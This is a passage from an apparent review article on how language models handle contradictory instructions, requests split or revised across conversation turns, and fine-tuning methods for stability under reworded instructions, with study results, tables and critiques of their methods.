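### Which demand wins

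When a model satisfies one of two contradictory demands without comment, their order affects which one it follows. A study by He and colleagues placed the new constraint either before or after the one it contradicted, and models were more likely to follow whichever came later. OpenAI's 2025 rules also favour the later instruction, although according to Mowshowitz, the February version ranked explicit instructions above implicit ones before considering order. Favouring the later instruction makes sense when a user changes their mind during a conversation, but in a single prompt the last sentence may just be left over from an old template.

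Models also prefer some demands over others. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2024 by giving them pairs of contradictory constraints in one user message, in both orders. All six preferred lower case to capitals, more sentences to fewer, and avoiding keywords to including them. They differed on word count. When given both "at least 300 words" and "less than 50 words", Qwen-7B strongly favoured the short text and Llama-8B the long one.

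The stated source of a demand also affects whether models follow it. Three of the models received prompts that attributed one demand to a large majority, such as 90% of experts, and the other to a minority. Among responses that satisfied exactly one demand, 62% to 78% followed the majority. The researchers balanced the order and attribution of the demands, so a model that ignored the source would follow the majority half the time.

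### Two personas at once

Word limits are easy to check, but many prompts contain broader demands about roles and values. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, studied eight pairs of opposed personas:

- maximally helpful and safety-first assistant
- quantitative analyst and plain-speaking explainer
- buyer and seller
- supportive ally and critic
- risk-taker and risk-avoider
- conservative and progressive
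- Kantian, who judges acts by duty, and utilitarian, who judges them by their consequences
- introvert and extravert

The system prompt, which a developer writes to set up the model, assigned both personas and gave neither priority. Five small or mid-sized models (Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) did 20 tasks for each pair of personas, such as advising whether to bet a day's income on a horse race. Half of the tasks favoured one persona and half favoured the other. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the responses.

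| Response | Asked whether the personas are compatible | Doing a task |
|---|---|---|
| States that they are incompatible | 33% | 7% |
| Mentions a tension | 63% | 43% |
| Mentions neither | 4% | 50% |

Models raised the conflict in 96% of responses when asked directly, but did not mention it in half of their task responses. Lee and colleagues call this silent arbitration, and conclude that an inability to recognise the conflict does not explain the omission.

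The 96% is weaker evidence of recognition than it looks. Asking whether two personas are compatible invites the model to look for a problem, and Lee and colleagues report no results for compatible pairs, which would have shown how often the model reports a problem where none exists. Most of the answers also described a tension rather than an incompatibility.

The model also stays silent partly because it is following instructions. Two of the three versions of the system prompt instructed it to respond as the person described, and the third instructed it to answer from a "single, combined identity". A model that discusses its contradictory personality is arguably breaking that instruction. In such an application, a warning would usually be more useful to the developer than to the user, because the user didn't write the personas.

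In the tasks, models took one side in 45% of responses, compromised in 30%, presented the two views separately in 23%, and refused or asked which side to take in 2%. Across all pairs, one-sided responses were split almost evenly between the first and second personas (52% to 48%), but there were strong preferences within pairs. One-sided responses favoured the buyer over the seller by 34 percentage points, and almost none took the quantitative analyst's side.

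Many apparent compromises weren't balanced either. The judge scored each response on a five-point scale from −2 (entirely the first persona) to +2 (entirely the second), and 35% of the compromises received a score other than 0. With a second judge, GLM-5.2, the share was 54%, so the exact figure is uncertain. Of the compromises between buyer and seller, 62% leaned towards the buyer.

Lee and colleagues counted digits as a check that didn't depend on a judge. Models with only the analyst persona used 12 to 19 digits per 100 words, and those with only the plain speaker persona used fewer than 3. With both personas, many responses had far fewer figures than the analyst alone would have given. Leaning toward the plain speaker isn't necessarily a mistake, since a patient may well prefer plain language, but neither the developer nor the user chose that.

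The order of the personas made little difference overall. Among responses that favoured one persona, 52.5% favoured the first. In *ConInstruct*, by contrast, models tended to follow the later constraint. The results perhaps differ because He and colleagues placed the new constraint apart from the one it contradicted, while Lee and colleagues presented the personas as a pair.

### Framing and rewording

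Lee and colleagues presented each pair in three ways. The first said that the model was both personas, the second described each under its own heading ("As a …"), and the third gave the descriptions without naming the personas. To compare how models responded, they used the total variation distance. If *P*(*s*) and *Q*(*s*) are the shares of responses that use strategy *s* under two prompts, such as compromising or taking the first persona's side, then

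TVD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ × Σ |*P*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*)|.

The result is the share of responses that would have to switch strategy for the two distributions to match. It averaged 0.283 between the three framings, but only 0.032 between four rewordings of the first framing. Separate headings led to more responses that kept the views apart, and leaving out the names led to more one-sided responses.

The ratio of almost nine to one exaggerates the difference between framing and rewording in general. The rewordings changed only the words that joined the personas, for example from "both … and" to "as well as", whereas the framings changed the structure of the prompt. A fuller rewording might have had a larger effect. Separate headings suggest that the developer wants two separate views, so a model that gives two may be following the prompt correctly. The effect also varied widely between pairs, from 0.123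 for the two moral theories to 0.609 for introvert and extravert.

### When one instruction outranks the other

A conflict between the system message and the user's message is different because a priority rule, such as OpenAI's ranking of developers above users, determines which one the model should follow. Geng and colleagues tested six models on such conflicts, using 100 tasks and six pairs of constraints. The models met a single constraint 75% to 91% of the time without a conflict, but with one they followed the system message in only 9.6% (Qwen-7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o-mini) of responses on average. Stressing in the system message that the model must always follow the constraint raised GPT-4o's rate on simple prompts from 47.0% to 63.8%. Models mentioned the conflict in only 0.1% to 20.3% of responses. Newer models may do better, since OpenAI describes reinforcement learning that rewards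 a model for following the higher-ranking instruction. OpenAI also warns that a model that understands the ranking can still fail this training because an instruction is too complicated, and that some conflicts are subjective.

### OpenAI's advice to developers

Developers can also contradict themselves within one system message, particularly when several people edit it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* warns that contradictory or vague prompts can be "more damaging to GPT-5 than to other models", but gives no measurements of the damage. According to the guide, GPT-5 spends reasoning tokens trying to reconcile the instructions, while other models pick one at random. However, results from *ConInstruct* and *Control Illusion* suggest that the choice isn't random.

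Its example is a prompt for an assistant that books medical appointments. One rule forbids booking without the patient's recorded consent, but another tells the assistant to assign urgent cases a slot without contacting the patient. The prompt also requires the assistant to look up the patient's profile before doing anything else, but then says it must direct emergencies to 911 immediately.

OpenAI fixes the second conflict by adding an exception for emergencies. It tries to fix the first by having the assistant inform the patient before assigning the slot. But an informed patient has not necessarily consented, so the repaired prompt still seems to contain a contradiction. If OpenAI can miss one in a short example, developers will probably miss some in prompts several pages long.

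OpenAI's later guides contain less about contradictions. OpenAI recommends checking for conflicting instructions when GPT-5.1 misbehaves. *Using GPT-5.6* recommends stating each rule once. It also shows how a prompt can reconcile brevity with completeness, by telling the model to keep all required facts, decisions and caveats and to cut introductions and repetition first. The current guide for GPT-6.2 has no warning about contradictory prompts. This could mean newer models handle them better, but OpenAI provides no evidence either way.

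According to *GPT-5 Prompt Migration and Improvement using the new prompt optimizer*, OpenAI's prompt optimiser also removes contradictions. The tool still has to select which instruction to keep, but the developer can inspect its selection.

### Refuse, ask or choose

Refusing is sensible when satisfying half of the request could be worse than doing nothing, as when an assistant can't tell whether it needs a patient's consent. For most writing tasks, though, refusing means ignoring instructions the model could have followed. A prompt for an email may give two incompatible sentence counts but also a dozen requirements that the model could meet. A refusal that doesn't name the conflict also doesn't tell the user what to fix.

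He and colleagues think it is best for the model to ask the user, because only the user knows which demand matters more. The question can be as specific as "Do you want five sentences or ten?" But asking delays the work, so the model has to weigh asking against guessing here too. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI recommends interrupting the user only when the agent is blocked, the task changes significantly, the user has to make a decision, or the next action is destructive or irreversible. Developers can also let the model ask and, while it waits, continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

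The model can instead follow one instruction and tell the user which, for example by writing the five-sentence email and adding that it couldn't also have ten sentences. The user gets something useful at once and knows what to change. If the text is short, the model can supply both versions. Choosing one instruction works badly for actions that the user can't undo, and a note at the end of a long report is easy to miss.

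Choosing silently is reasonable when demands are only in tension, since a model that commented on every request to be "brief but thorough" would soon become tiresome. Silence can also be necessary when a program reads the output, because an unexpected remark may break the program, though a developer can provide a separate field for warnings. Silence is much harder to justify for a true contradiction, because the model's own preferences determine which requirement is met, and the user may send the email believing that it meets them all.

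The best choice also depends on how often the model detects conflicts that don't exist. If it asks before answering, each false alarm delays a request it could have completed, whereas if it answers and adds a note, the user only has to read one mistaken sentence. For text that is easy to revise, answering with a note is therefore the safer default while false alarms remain common.

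## Requests that arrive in pieces or change during a conversation

In a conversation, a later instruction can replace an earlier one instead of contradicting it, so the model has to keep track of which requirements still apply.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report and, after seeing a draft, adds "at most 200 words". If they wanted this all along, they have revealed a requirement, which can only narrow the set of acceptable summaries. If they then write "actually, make it 400 to 500", they have revised the requirement, and summaries that met the old limit now fail. If they write "forget the limit", they have withdrawn it, and the set of acceptable summaries grows again. A user can also consider a change and decide against it ("Would 100 be better? No, leave it"), which should leave the requirements as they were. A model that treats a revision as an additional requirement will try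 to obey two contradictory limits, which the user never intended.

### Cutting an instruction into parts

Users often leave a requirement out of their first message and supply it later in the conversation, and the model then has to take it into account. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this. They took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks, covering programming, database queries, calls to software tools, maths, table captions and document summaries. GPT-4o split each instruction into parts, and the researchers checked and edited the result. The first part gives the goal, and each of the others adds one detail.

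GPT-4o-mini then played the user. It revealed at most one part per message, in its own words, and chose whichever part best fitted the conversation. One maths problem has five parts, shown here in their original order:

| Message | What the user reveals | Best answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wants to know when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight | None possible |
| 2 | The fight is with Jay's sister | None possible |
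| 3 | Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour | None possible |
| 4 | Jay needs 60 | 60 / 20 = 3 hours |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | 60 / (20 − 8) = 5 hours |

Answering "3 hours" after the fourth message is reasonable, but the model then has to abandon that answer when the fifth arrives.

Each instruction also came in two single-message versions. The full version was the original text, and the list version gave all the parts as bullet points. The list version is a control, since models would do badly on it too if splitting the instruction had lost information or made the wording confusing.

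Fifteen models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted each version ten times. When the parts came together in a list, the models scored 95.1% as high as with the full instruction. When the parts came one by one, they scored 39% lower than with the full instruction. Strong models lost about as much as weak ones. GPT-4.1 kept 61.8% of its performance and Llama-3.1-8B kept 62.5%. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, even splitting an instruction into two parts lowered scores.

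Translation was an exception. The same two models did about as well when each message supplied two more sentences to translate as when they received the whole document at once. This is because new sentences rarely change the translation of earlier ones, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

The simulation is harsh because few people reveal exactly one detail per message. It is also lenient on tasks with a right answer. The conversation ended as soon as the model got it right, so the model had several attempts when the instruction was split but only one when it was given in full.

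### Lower peaks and wider spread

Laban and colleagues divided the loss into two parts, using the scores from the ten runs of each instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is how well a model scores in its good runs, and unreliability is the gap in score between its good and bad runs. Averaged over instructions, aptitude was 16% lower when instructions were split than when they were given in full, and unreliability was 112% higher. A model's good and bad runs on the same split instruction differed by about 50 points out of 100.

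In an invented example from the paper, a model attempts ten instructions ten times each, and either part can lower its average from 90 to 60.

| What the model does | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: always solves nine, never solves the tenth | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Split: always solves six, never solves the other four | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Split: solves nine in six or seven runs out of ten, never solves the tenth | 60 | 90 | 90 |

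The real results are closer to the last row, so Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation when one goes badly and put everything they have said so far into the first message.

These measures are less informative about the cause than their names imply. Four of the six tasks score each answer as either right (100) or wrong (0). On such a task, a model that succeeds in two to eight of ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, so its success rate could fall from 80% to 20% without changing either number. Greater unreliability therefore shows that the model sometimes fails on instructions it can solve, but anything that makes it fail more often could be the cause.

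Sampling randomness isn't the main reason models are less reliable when instructions are split across a conversation. When GPT-4o's randomness setting was zero, its unreliability was 2.8 on full instructions. It was still 29.7 on split ones, even with the simulated user's setting also at zero. Some randomness remains at that setting, and one different word early in a conversation can change the rest of it.

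### Unreliable models or misunderstood users?

Laban and colleagues looked for causes in the conversations. In programming and maths, models that first attempted an answer in the first fifth of a conversation scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 for those that first did so in the last fifth. Answers grew from one attempt to the next, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to full instructions. This suggests that models kept adding to old drafts instead of starting again. Models also made less use of the middle of the conversation. In summaries written after eight messages, 20% of citations were to documents from the last message and 8% to documents from the second.

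These correlations don't prove that answering early causes the failure. A model may answer early mainly when the opening message makes the task look simpler than it is. Laban and colleagues conclude that models are unreliable in conversation and that developers should train them to do better.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute this. They argue that early guesses are a sensible result of training models to be helpful, and that the real problem is a gap between what users mean and what models infer. They express the probability of a response *R* to a conversation *C* as a sum over everything the user might want:

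*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *I*) × *P*(*I* | *C*)

Here *I* is a possible intent. The first factor is the model's ability to do a task once the task is clear, and the second is its ability to infer the task from the conversation. Liu and colleagues think only the second gets worse.

Their remedy adds a rewriting step:

1. Collect a few tasks that the model failed in conversation but solved from a complete prompt. They used five of each type.
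2. Have a language model, the refiner, compare each failed conversation with the complete prompt and write general rules. One rule was to gather the numbers and details that the user gave and ignore the assistant's guesses.
3. Have another model, the mediator, apply these rules to each new conversation and write one complete request.
4. Give the assistant only this request.

The table shows average scores for programming, database queries, tool calls and maths.

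| Model | Full | Split | Split, with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

The paper reports 92.7% for GPT-5.2 with full instructions, but the model's four task scores average 91.1%. Rewriting recovered about 60% of each model's loss. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst of five runs, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that misunderstanding had caused the unreliability. A memory tool that retrieves facts from earlier messages raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5%.

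The method works, but Liu and colleagues' theory of why is less convincing. They argue that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap, because the conversation lacks information about what the user wants. That information is missing after the first message, but the user has supplied every part of the task by the last. In the list version, models can usually solve the task from those parts alone.

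They also point out that all models lose a similar share of their performance. (They put the loss at about 60%, but that is the share the models keep.) They infer that all the models fall back on the same idea of an average user, but any weakness the models have in common would produce the same pattern.

Rewriting also both states what the user wants and hides the model's old replies, so its success could come from either change. Much of the gain may come from having all the requirements in one place. When Laban and colleagues had the simulated user repeat everything in a final message, GPT-4o-mini recovered 44% of its loss and GPT-4o recovered 52%. This method used no rules about how the user writes.

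### Evidence that could settle it

To tell whether a model is misled by its own earlier replies or misunderstands what the user wants, researchers need to change one factor at a time. If the earlier replies mislead it, removing them should help even when the user's messages stay the same. If it misunderstands the user, it should answer incorrectly when asked what the user wants, and correcting it should help even if the earlier replies remain.

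In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 2,973 conversations with split instructions and replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged." The five models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, then wrote a new final answer. Scores rose by only 2.7 points out of 100 on average. In a subset of 264 conversations, scores rose by 6.9 points with the short replacement and by 6.8 when it was repeated to match the length of the original reply, so the length of the old replies wasn't the problem.

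A small average could hide larger effects in both directions, because old replies can contain useful work as well as mistakes. Li and colleagues therefore took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with the full instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure is high partly because they tried about six replacements per conversation. If each had a 15% chance of helping by luck, about 62% of the conversations would have improved. They also replayed some of the Qwen3-14B conversations without edits, and replacing replies helped more than replaying alone. Old replies evidently do some harm, but they don't seem to explain most of the loss.

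Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to ask or wait while information was missing, and then to answer as they would have from the list version. On maths problems, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance without any information about individual users. This contradicts the claim that training can't close the gap. The result is still compatible with a weaker form of the intent explanation, because training and testing used the same kind of simulated user. The models could have learned how that user talks, for instance that a fragment such as "20 per hour" adds a detail rather than confirming the model's last guess.

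### Searching with half a question

Some of the loss has nothing to do with having a conversation. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, studied systems that search a collection of documents and give what they find to a language model. They used 750 questions that require facts from several documents, ten models and seven search methods. The full, list and split versions allowed them to divide the loss:

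full − split = (full − list) + (list − split)

The first bracket shows the points lost by reformulating the question as a set of conversational clues, and the second shows the points lost by spreading those clues over several messages. Scores are out of 100 and based on how many words an answer shares with the correct one. A negative number is a gain. Each search used all of the user's messages up to that point.

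| Search method | Cost of reformulating | Cost of spreading | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches keywords | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense, which compares meanings as vectors | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG, which extracts names first | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No search | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Reformulating lowered scores by an average of 5.8 points across the seven search methods, and spreading recovered 0.6 points. Keyword search had the largest drop because conversational phrasing changes the words it has to match. With BM25, the share of needed passages found in the first five results fell from 45.6% to 18.6%. HippoRAG and two similar methods first have a language model pick out names or keywords, and reformulating lowered their scores by no more than 2.8 points.

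Spreading a question over several messages can help because each new message triggers another search, which can find passages that the single list query missed. But when the system had found every relevant passage for both the full and the split question, Handa and Azad found that answers to the split question scored 11.6 points lower. The models therefore had trouble combining evidence that arrived over several turns.

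One model, Gemma-4-31B, avoided almost all of the loss. It averaged only 0.7 points lower on split questions than on full ones, although it ranked fifth of ten on full ones. Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma on full questions, but the two were level on split ones. Gemma's unreliability nearly doubled when questions were split, however, so its answers became less predictable even though its average barely changed. The scoring also counts the best answer given at any point in a conversation, so a user who can't tell which answer is best may see a drop of more than 0.7 points.

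### When users revise or switch tasks

In all of these experiments, the user wants the same thing throughout. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also varied what the user wanted. Its simulated user could reveal a detail ("I'm vegan"), revise one (a restaurant in Brooklyn, not New York in general) or switch tasks (book the restaurant instead of finding one). Details such as the place carry over after a switch, so the model still needs information from the earlier conversation.

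To keep the grading automatic, they built each conversation backwards. They took a benchmark problem with a known answer, made it the user's final request, and had GPT-5.1 invent earlier values and tasks that could plausibly lead to it. The main test had two reveals, two revisions and two switches. Each cell compares accuracy on the original problem with accuracy after those six changes:

| Model | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
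|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% → 82% | 72% → 66% | 49% → 34% | 72% → 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% → 82% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% → 78.5% | 76% → 53% | 36% → 15% | 76% → 76% |

Tack and colleagues describe relative drops of up to about 30%, which fits their results for maths and database queries, but some of the drops in web research and software repair were much larger. GPT-5.1 scored zero on software repair mostly because it was limited to 100 tool calls per turn and tended to use them up exploring the code. DeepSeek, which lost nothing on software repair, had 200 calls. There were only 50 software tasks, so GPT-5.5's drop from 86% to 80% is a difference of three tasks.

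Switches lowered scores the most in maths. GPT-5.5 scored 96% after two reveals, 97% after two revisions and 87.5% after two switches. In web research, however, reveals alone cut its score from 65% to 46%, perhaps because the agent used its early searches on an incomplete question.

The 3-point loss from reveals is much smaller than the losses that Laban and colleagues found, but the conversations differ. With only two reveals, the user can state most of the problem at the start, and phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention" mark what follows as an addition.

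Tack and colleagues also ran the other two tests that help separate the explanations. After each turn in the maths conversations, they asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after two reveals and 96% after two revisions, but only 82% after two switches. In the second test, which used database queries, they told GPT-5.5 at every turn exactly what the user wanted but left the old conversation in place. Its score after switches rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for the original single-message problem. Misunderstanding the user thus seems to account for about two thirds of the 15-point loss.

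### Changes that the user rejects

A rejected suggestion is a cleaner test of whether a model can identify which requirements apply, because the correct answer stays the same. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a test, Intent-Eval, from 414 of Laban and colleagues' split tasks.

In one task, a chef buys 4 bags of onions, each weighing 50 pounds, at $1.50 a pound. The answer is 4 × 50 × $1.50 = $300. After revealing the number of bags, the user does one of four things:

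- continues with the weight and the price
- asks two questions about why the number of bags matters
- suggests 2 bags and then accepts the change, which makes the answer $150
- suggests 2 bags and then rejects the change, which leaves it at $300

The eight models in the main comparison included GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. These are their average scores:

| What the user does | All in one message | Over several messages |
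|---|---|---|
| Continues normally | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Asks two clarifying questions | Not tested | 51.0% |
| Suggests a change and accepts it | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Suggests a change and rejects it | 84.2% | 47.4% |

Splitting the task still caused by far the largest loss, so the problem that Laban and colleagues found in 2025 persists in newer models. Programming is a partial exception. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99% on programming tasks whether they were given in full or split, but its score fell to 44% when the user accepted a change.

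A rejected change lowered accuracy by another 8.1 points, but more than half of that drop also appeared when the user only asked two questions. The effect specific to the rejected change is therefore closer to 3.6 points. The effect grew with repetition, and after four rejected changes the accuracy of four of the models had fallen by 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 after four rounds of harmless questions.

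Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as if it still applied. In one problem, the user suggested raising a worker's pay from $0.80 to $0.90 per task and then rejected the idea, but GPT-5.6 Luna still calculated with $0.90. Across ten models, 59.6% of the new errors after a rejected change contained the rejected content. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it in each case, because the check covered the whole response, and a model can mention a rejected value without using it.

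The size of the loss from splitting requests is also open to question. On split database queries, five models of different strength all scored between 42% and 43%, which suggests that something in the test held them all back. The test scores only the final response, so a model would fail if it responded just to the user's last message instead of restating the whole answer, even though doing so would be harmless in many real conversations.

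### Training with a single-turn teacher

Models do much better when they get the whole task at once, so Chen and colleagues trained a model for conversations using how it behaves when one message contains the whole task. Their method, Intent-OPSD, extends the one in *Found in Conversation* to requests that change. It starts with two copies of the same model, a frozen teacher and a student that is trained.

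1. The student takes part in the whole conversation, including any suggested change and the user's decision, and writes a final answer.
2. The teacher sees a single complete prompt containing only the requirements that still apply. If the user rejected the change to 2 bags, the prompt says 4 bags. If the user accepted it, the prompt says 2.
3. At each position in the student's answer, both models calculate how likely every possible next token is, given what the student has written so far.
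4. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

For an answer of *n* tokens, the quantity that training reduces is

loss = (1/*n*) × Σ JS(*T*ₜ, *S*ₜ),

where *T*ₜ and *S*ₜ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at position *t*, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two match. Suppose the user has rejected the change and the student has written "The chef bought". The teacher has never seen the number 2 in this role, so it strongly favours "4". If the student gives "2" a substantial probability, training lowers it. Once training is over, the student works from the conversation alone.

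Chen and colleagues trained four open-weight models with 7 to 26 billion parameters, separately for each type of task. They compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's correct answers to the same conversations.

| What the user does | Before training | Fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues normally | 46.1% | 55.6% | 59.4% |
| Asks two clarifying questions | 42.7% | 51.8% | 55.6% |
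| Suggests a change and accepts it | 41.0% | 43.0% | 50.9% |
| Suggests a change and rejects it | 31.5% | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| Average | 40.3% | 47.4% | 51.1% |

The average gain of 10.8 points is substantial, but the method helped least with the problem in the paper's title, conversations in which the user rejects a suggested change. There it did no better than fine-tuning, and Qwen3-8B's maths score fell from 37.9% to 23.3%. The gap between normal conversations and those with a rejected change grew from 14.6 points to 20.9. The models mainly learned to assemble a request from its parts, and improved less at ignoring a suggestion the user had rejected.

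The teacher also needs a complete and correct statement of what the user wants by the end of the conversation. Intent-Eval has one for every task because the researchers started from complete instructions. For real conversations, someone would have to reconstruct this statement from the user's messages, and a mistake would train the student to follow the wrong requirements.

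## Training models to be stable under altered instructions

Intent-OPSD trains a model to answer a request scattered across a conversation as it would answer the same request in one complete prompt. Researchers have applied the same idea to wording, training models to respond to a misspelled or reworded instruction as they would to the original. This is useful only if the model still responds differently when a change in wording changes the instruction's meaning.

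### What stability should mean

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state the aim as a rule about pairs of prompts. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be two prompts and *y*₁ and *y*₂ the model's responses. *R* is a relation between the prompts, such as making the same request, and *S* is the relation the responses should then have, such as being equivalent. The consistency score is

φ = −1 if *R* holds for the prompts but *S* fails for the responses, and φ = 0 otherwise.

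Different choices of *R* and *S* give two kinds of rule. If *f* is the model and *g* is a change to the prompt that keeps its meaning, the response should stay the same:

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*).

This is invariance. If *g* changes the meaning, the response should change to match, which is equivariance:

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*′(*f*(*x*)).

For example, replacing "at most 200 words" with "no longer than 200 words" should not change a summary. Changing the limit to "at most 100 words" should shorten it, and *g*′ stands for that shortening.

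A model trained only to respond the same way when instructions are altered can succeed by ignoring part of the prompt. Suppose a model ignores qualifiers such as "at most" and writes about 230 words whenever a prompt mentions 200. It responds the same way to "at most 200 words", "no longer than 200 words" and "at least 200 words". Its responses are stable, but they exceed the limit in the first two cases and meet the minimum in the third only by chance.

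Pres and colleagues suggest that a program could compare responses to reworded prompts by matching strings. That works for quiz answers but not for summaries, because two different summaries can both be acceptable.

### Fine-tuning on noisy instructions

The simplest approach is to damage the instructions in the training data and leave the responses unchanged. Training then maximises the usual objective, the average of log *P*(response | damaged instruction).

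In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tested training on damaged instructions, using 122,806 examples from three public datasets. They damaged instructions either by deleting common words such as "the" and "of" or by shuffling, deleting, replacing, inserting or misspelling about a quarter of the words. They made five versions of the data, with between 0% and 100% of the instructions damaged, and trained Qwen-2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion) on each.

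Training on damaged instructions instead of clean ones improved accuracy only slightly. On MMLU with every test instruction damaged, it raised Llama-70B's accuracy from 71.4% to 72.8% and Qwen-7B's from 68.9% to 69.2%. On clean test instructions, it raised Llama-70B's accuracy from 78.1% to 78.6%.

Qwen-7B gained more on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. With damaged test instructions, it scored 50.6% after training on clean instructions and 54.8% after training with half the instructions damaged. But it had scored 54.9% before any instruction tuning, so damaging the training instructions mainly prevented a loss that training on clean ones caused.

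The scores on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, are hard to trust. After training on clean instructions, Qwen-7B scored 80.6% when the test instructions were clean, 12.6% when a quarter of them were damaged and 44.6% when all of them were. More damage should not raise a score, so the scoring may be faulty.

Randomly deleting or replacing words can also change what an instruction means. "Summarise this report in at most 200 words" can lose "at most", or "most" can become "least". The training response still has fewer than 200 words, so the model learns to ignore the changed wording. The cousin prompts that Dong and colleagues used for fine-tuning avoid this problem, because each prompt came with a response that met its requirements.

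### Flip-Flop Consistency and the majority answer

Noisy fine-tuning needs a good response for every instruction. Flip-Flop Consistency, which Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, developed for classification questions, uses the model's own majority answer instead:

1. Put a question into several templates, and record which answer the model finds most probable with each.
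2. If more than half of the templates produce the same answer, treat that answer as correct. Otherwise skip the question.
3. Train the model to give the majority answer a higher probability with every template.
4. Select the templates with which the model chose the majority answer most confidently. Move its probabilities with the other templates towards the average of this group.

For *V* templates and a majority answer *c*, the quantity that training reduces is

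loss = −(λ/*V*) × Σ log *P*(*c* | template *v*) + *w* × average KL(*P*ₛ ‖ *P̄*) + β × JS.

The first term carries out step 3. In the second term, *P̄* is the average distribution of the confident group and *P*ₛ is the distribution with one of the other templates. The last term brings the members of the confident group closer together. The weights λ, *w* and β control the strength of each term.

The following invented example uses five templates and assumes training succeeds completely. Agreement is the chance that two different templates, picked at random, produce the same answer. If three templates produce one answer and two produce another, agreement is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 40%.

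| Question | Answers | Correct answer | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a 250-word summary meet a limit of at most 200 words? | No, no, no, yes, yes | No | 60% → 100% | 40% → 100% |
| Does a summary of exactly 200 words meet that limit? | No, no, no, yes, yes | Yes | 40% → 0% | 40% → 100% |

The votes are split the same way on both questions, so the method can't distinguish the correct majority from the wrong one. Training raises agreement to 100% on both, which corrects the model's remaining errors on one question but removes its remaining correct answers on the other.

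Suppose each of five templates independently leads the model to the correct one of two answers 60% of the time. The majority answer is then correct 68% of the time. If each template leads to the correct answer 40% of the time, the majority answer is correct 32% of the time. Training the model on the majority answer therefore strengthens whichever tendency it already has.

Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets with 4 to 15 templates each. For Qwen2.5-3B, agreement rose by an average of 11.6 points and F1 by 8.9 points, but the results varied widely:

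| Dataset | Task | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | Choose the ending of a story | 85.2% → 97.3% | 85.4% → 96.3% |
| HellaSwag | Choose how a passage continues | 50.9% → 77.0% | 35.4% → 70.3% |
| WSC | Decide what a pronoun refers to | 74.3% → 75.2% | 42.4% → 41.7% |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense twice | 85.0% → 87.0% | 11.5% → 10.0% |

On the WiC dataset, the model's answers were consistent but inaccurate. They agreed 85% of the time even before training, probably because the model gave the same answer to nearly every question. The majority answers were least accurate on WiC, WSC and one other dataset, where the method raised agreement but improved accuracy little, if at all.

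Hejabi and colleagues also checked whether training had made the model treat all inputs alike. Training generally brought the hidden states for different wordings of a question closer together. On the four datasets where they could compare classes meaningfully, it kept the states for different correct answers at least as far apart as before. Training should have this effect under Liu and Chu's account of prompt sensitivity.

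The gains may be smaller in ordinary use. The method compares the probabilities of the answer options, and Hua and colleagues found that this exaggerates sensitivity to wording. The model's written answers may therefore change less. The method also works only for questions with a fixed set of answers, so it can't yet train a model to write summaries.

### Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing

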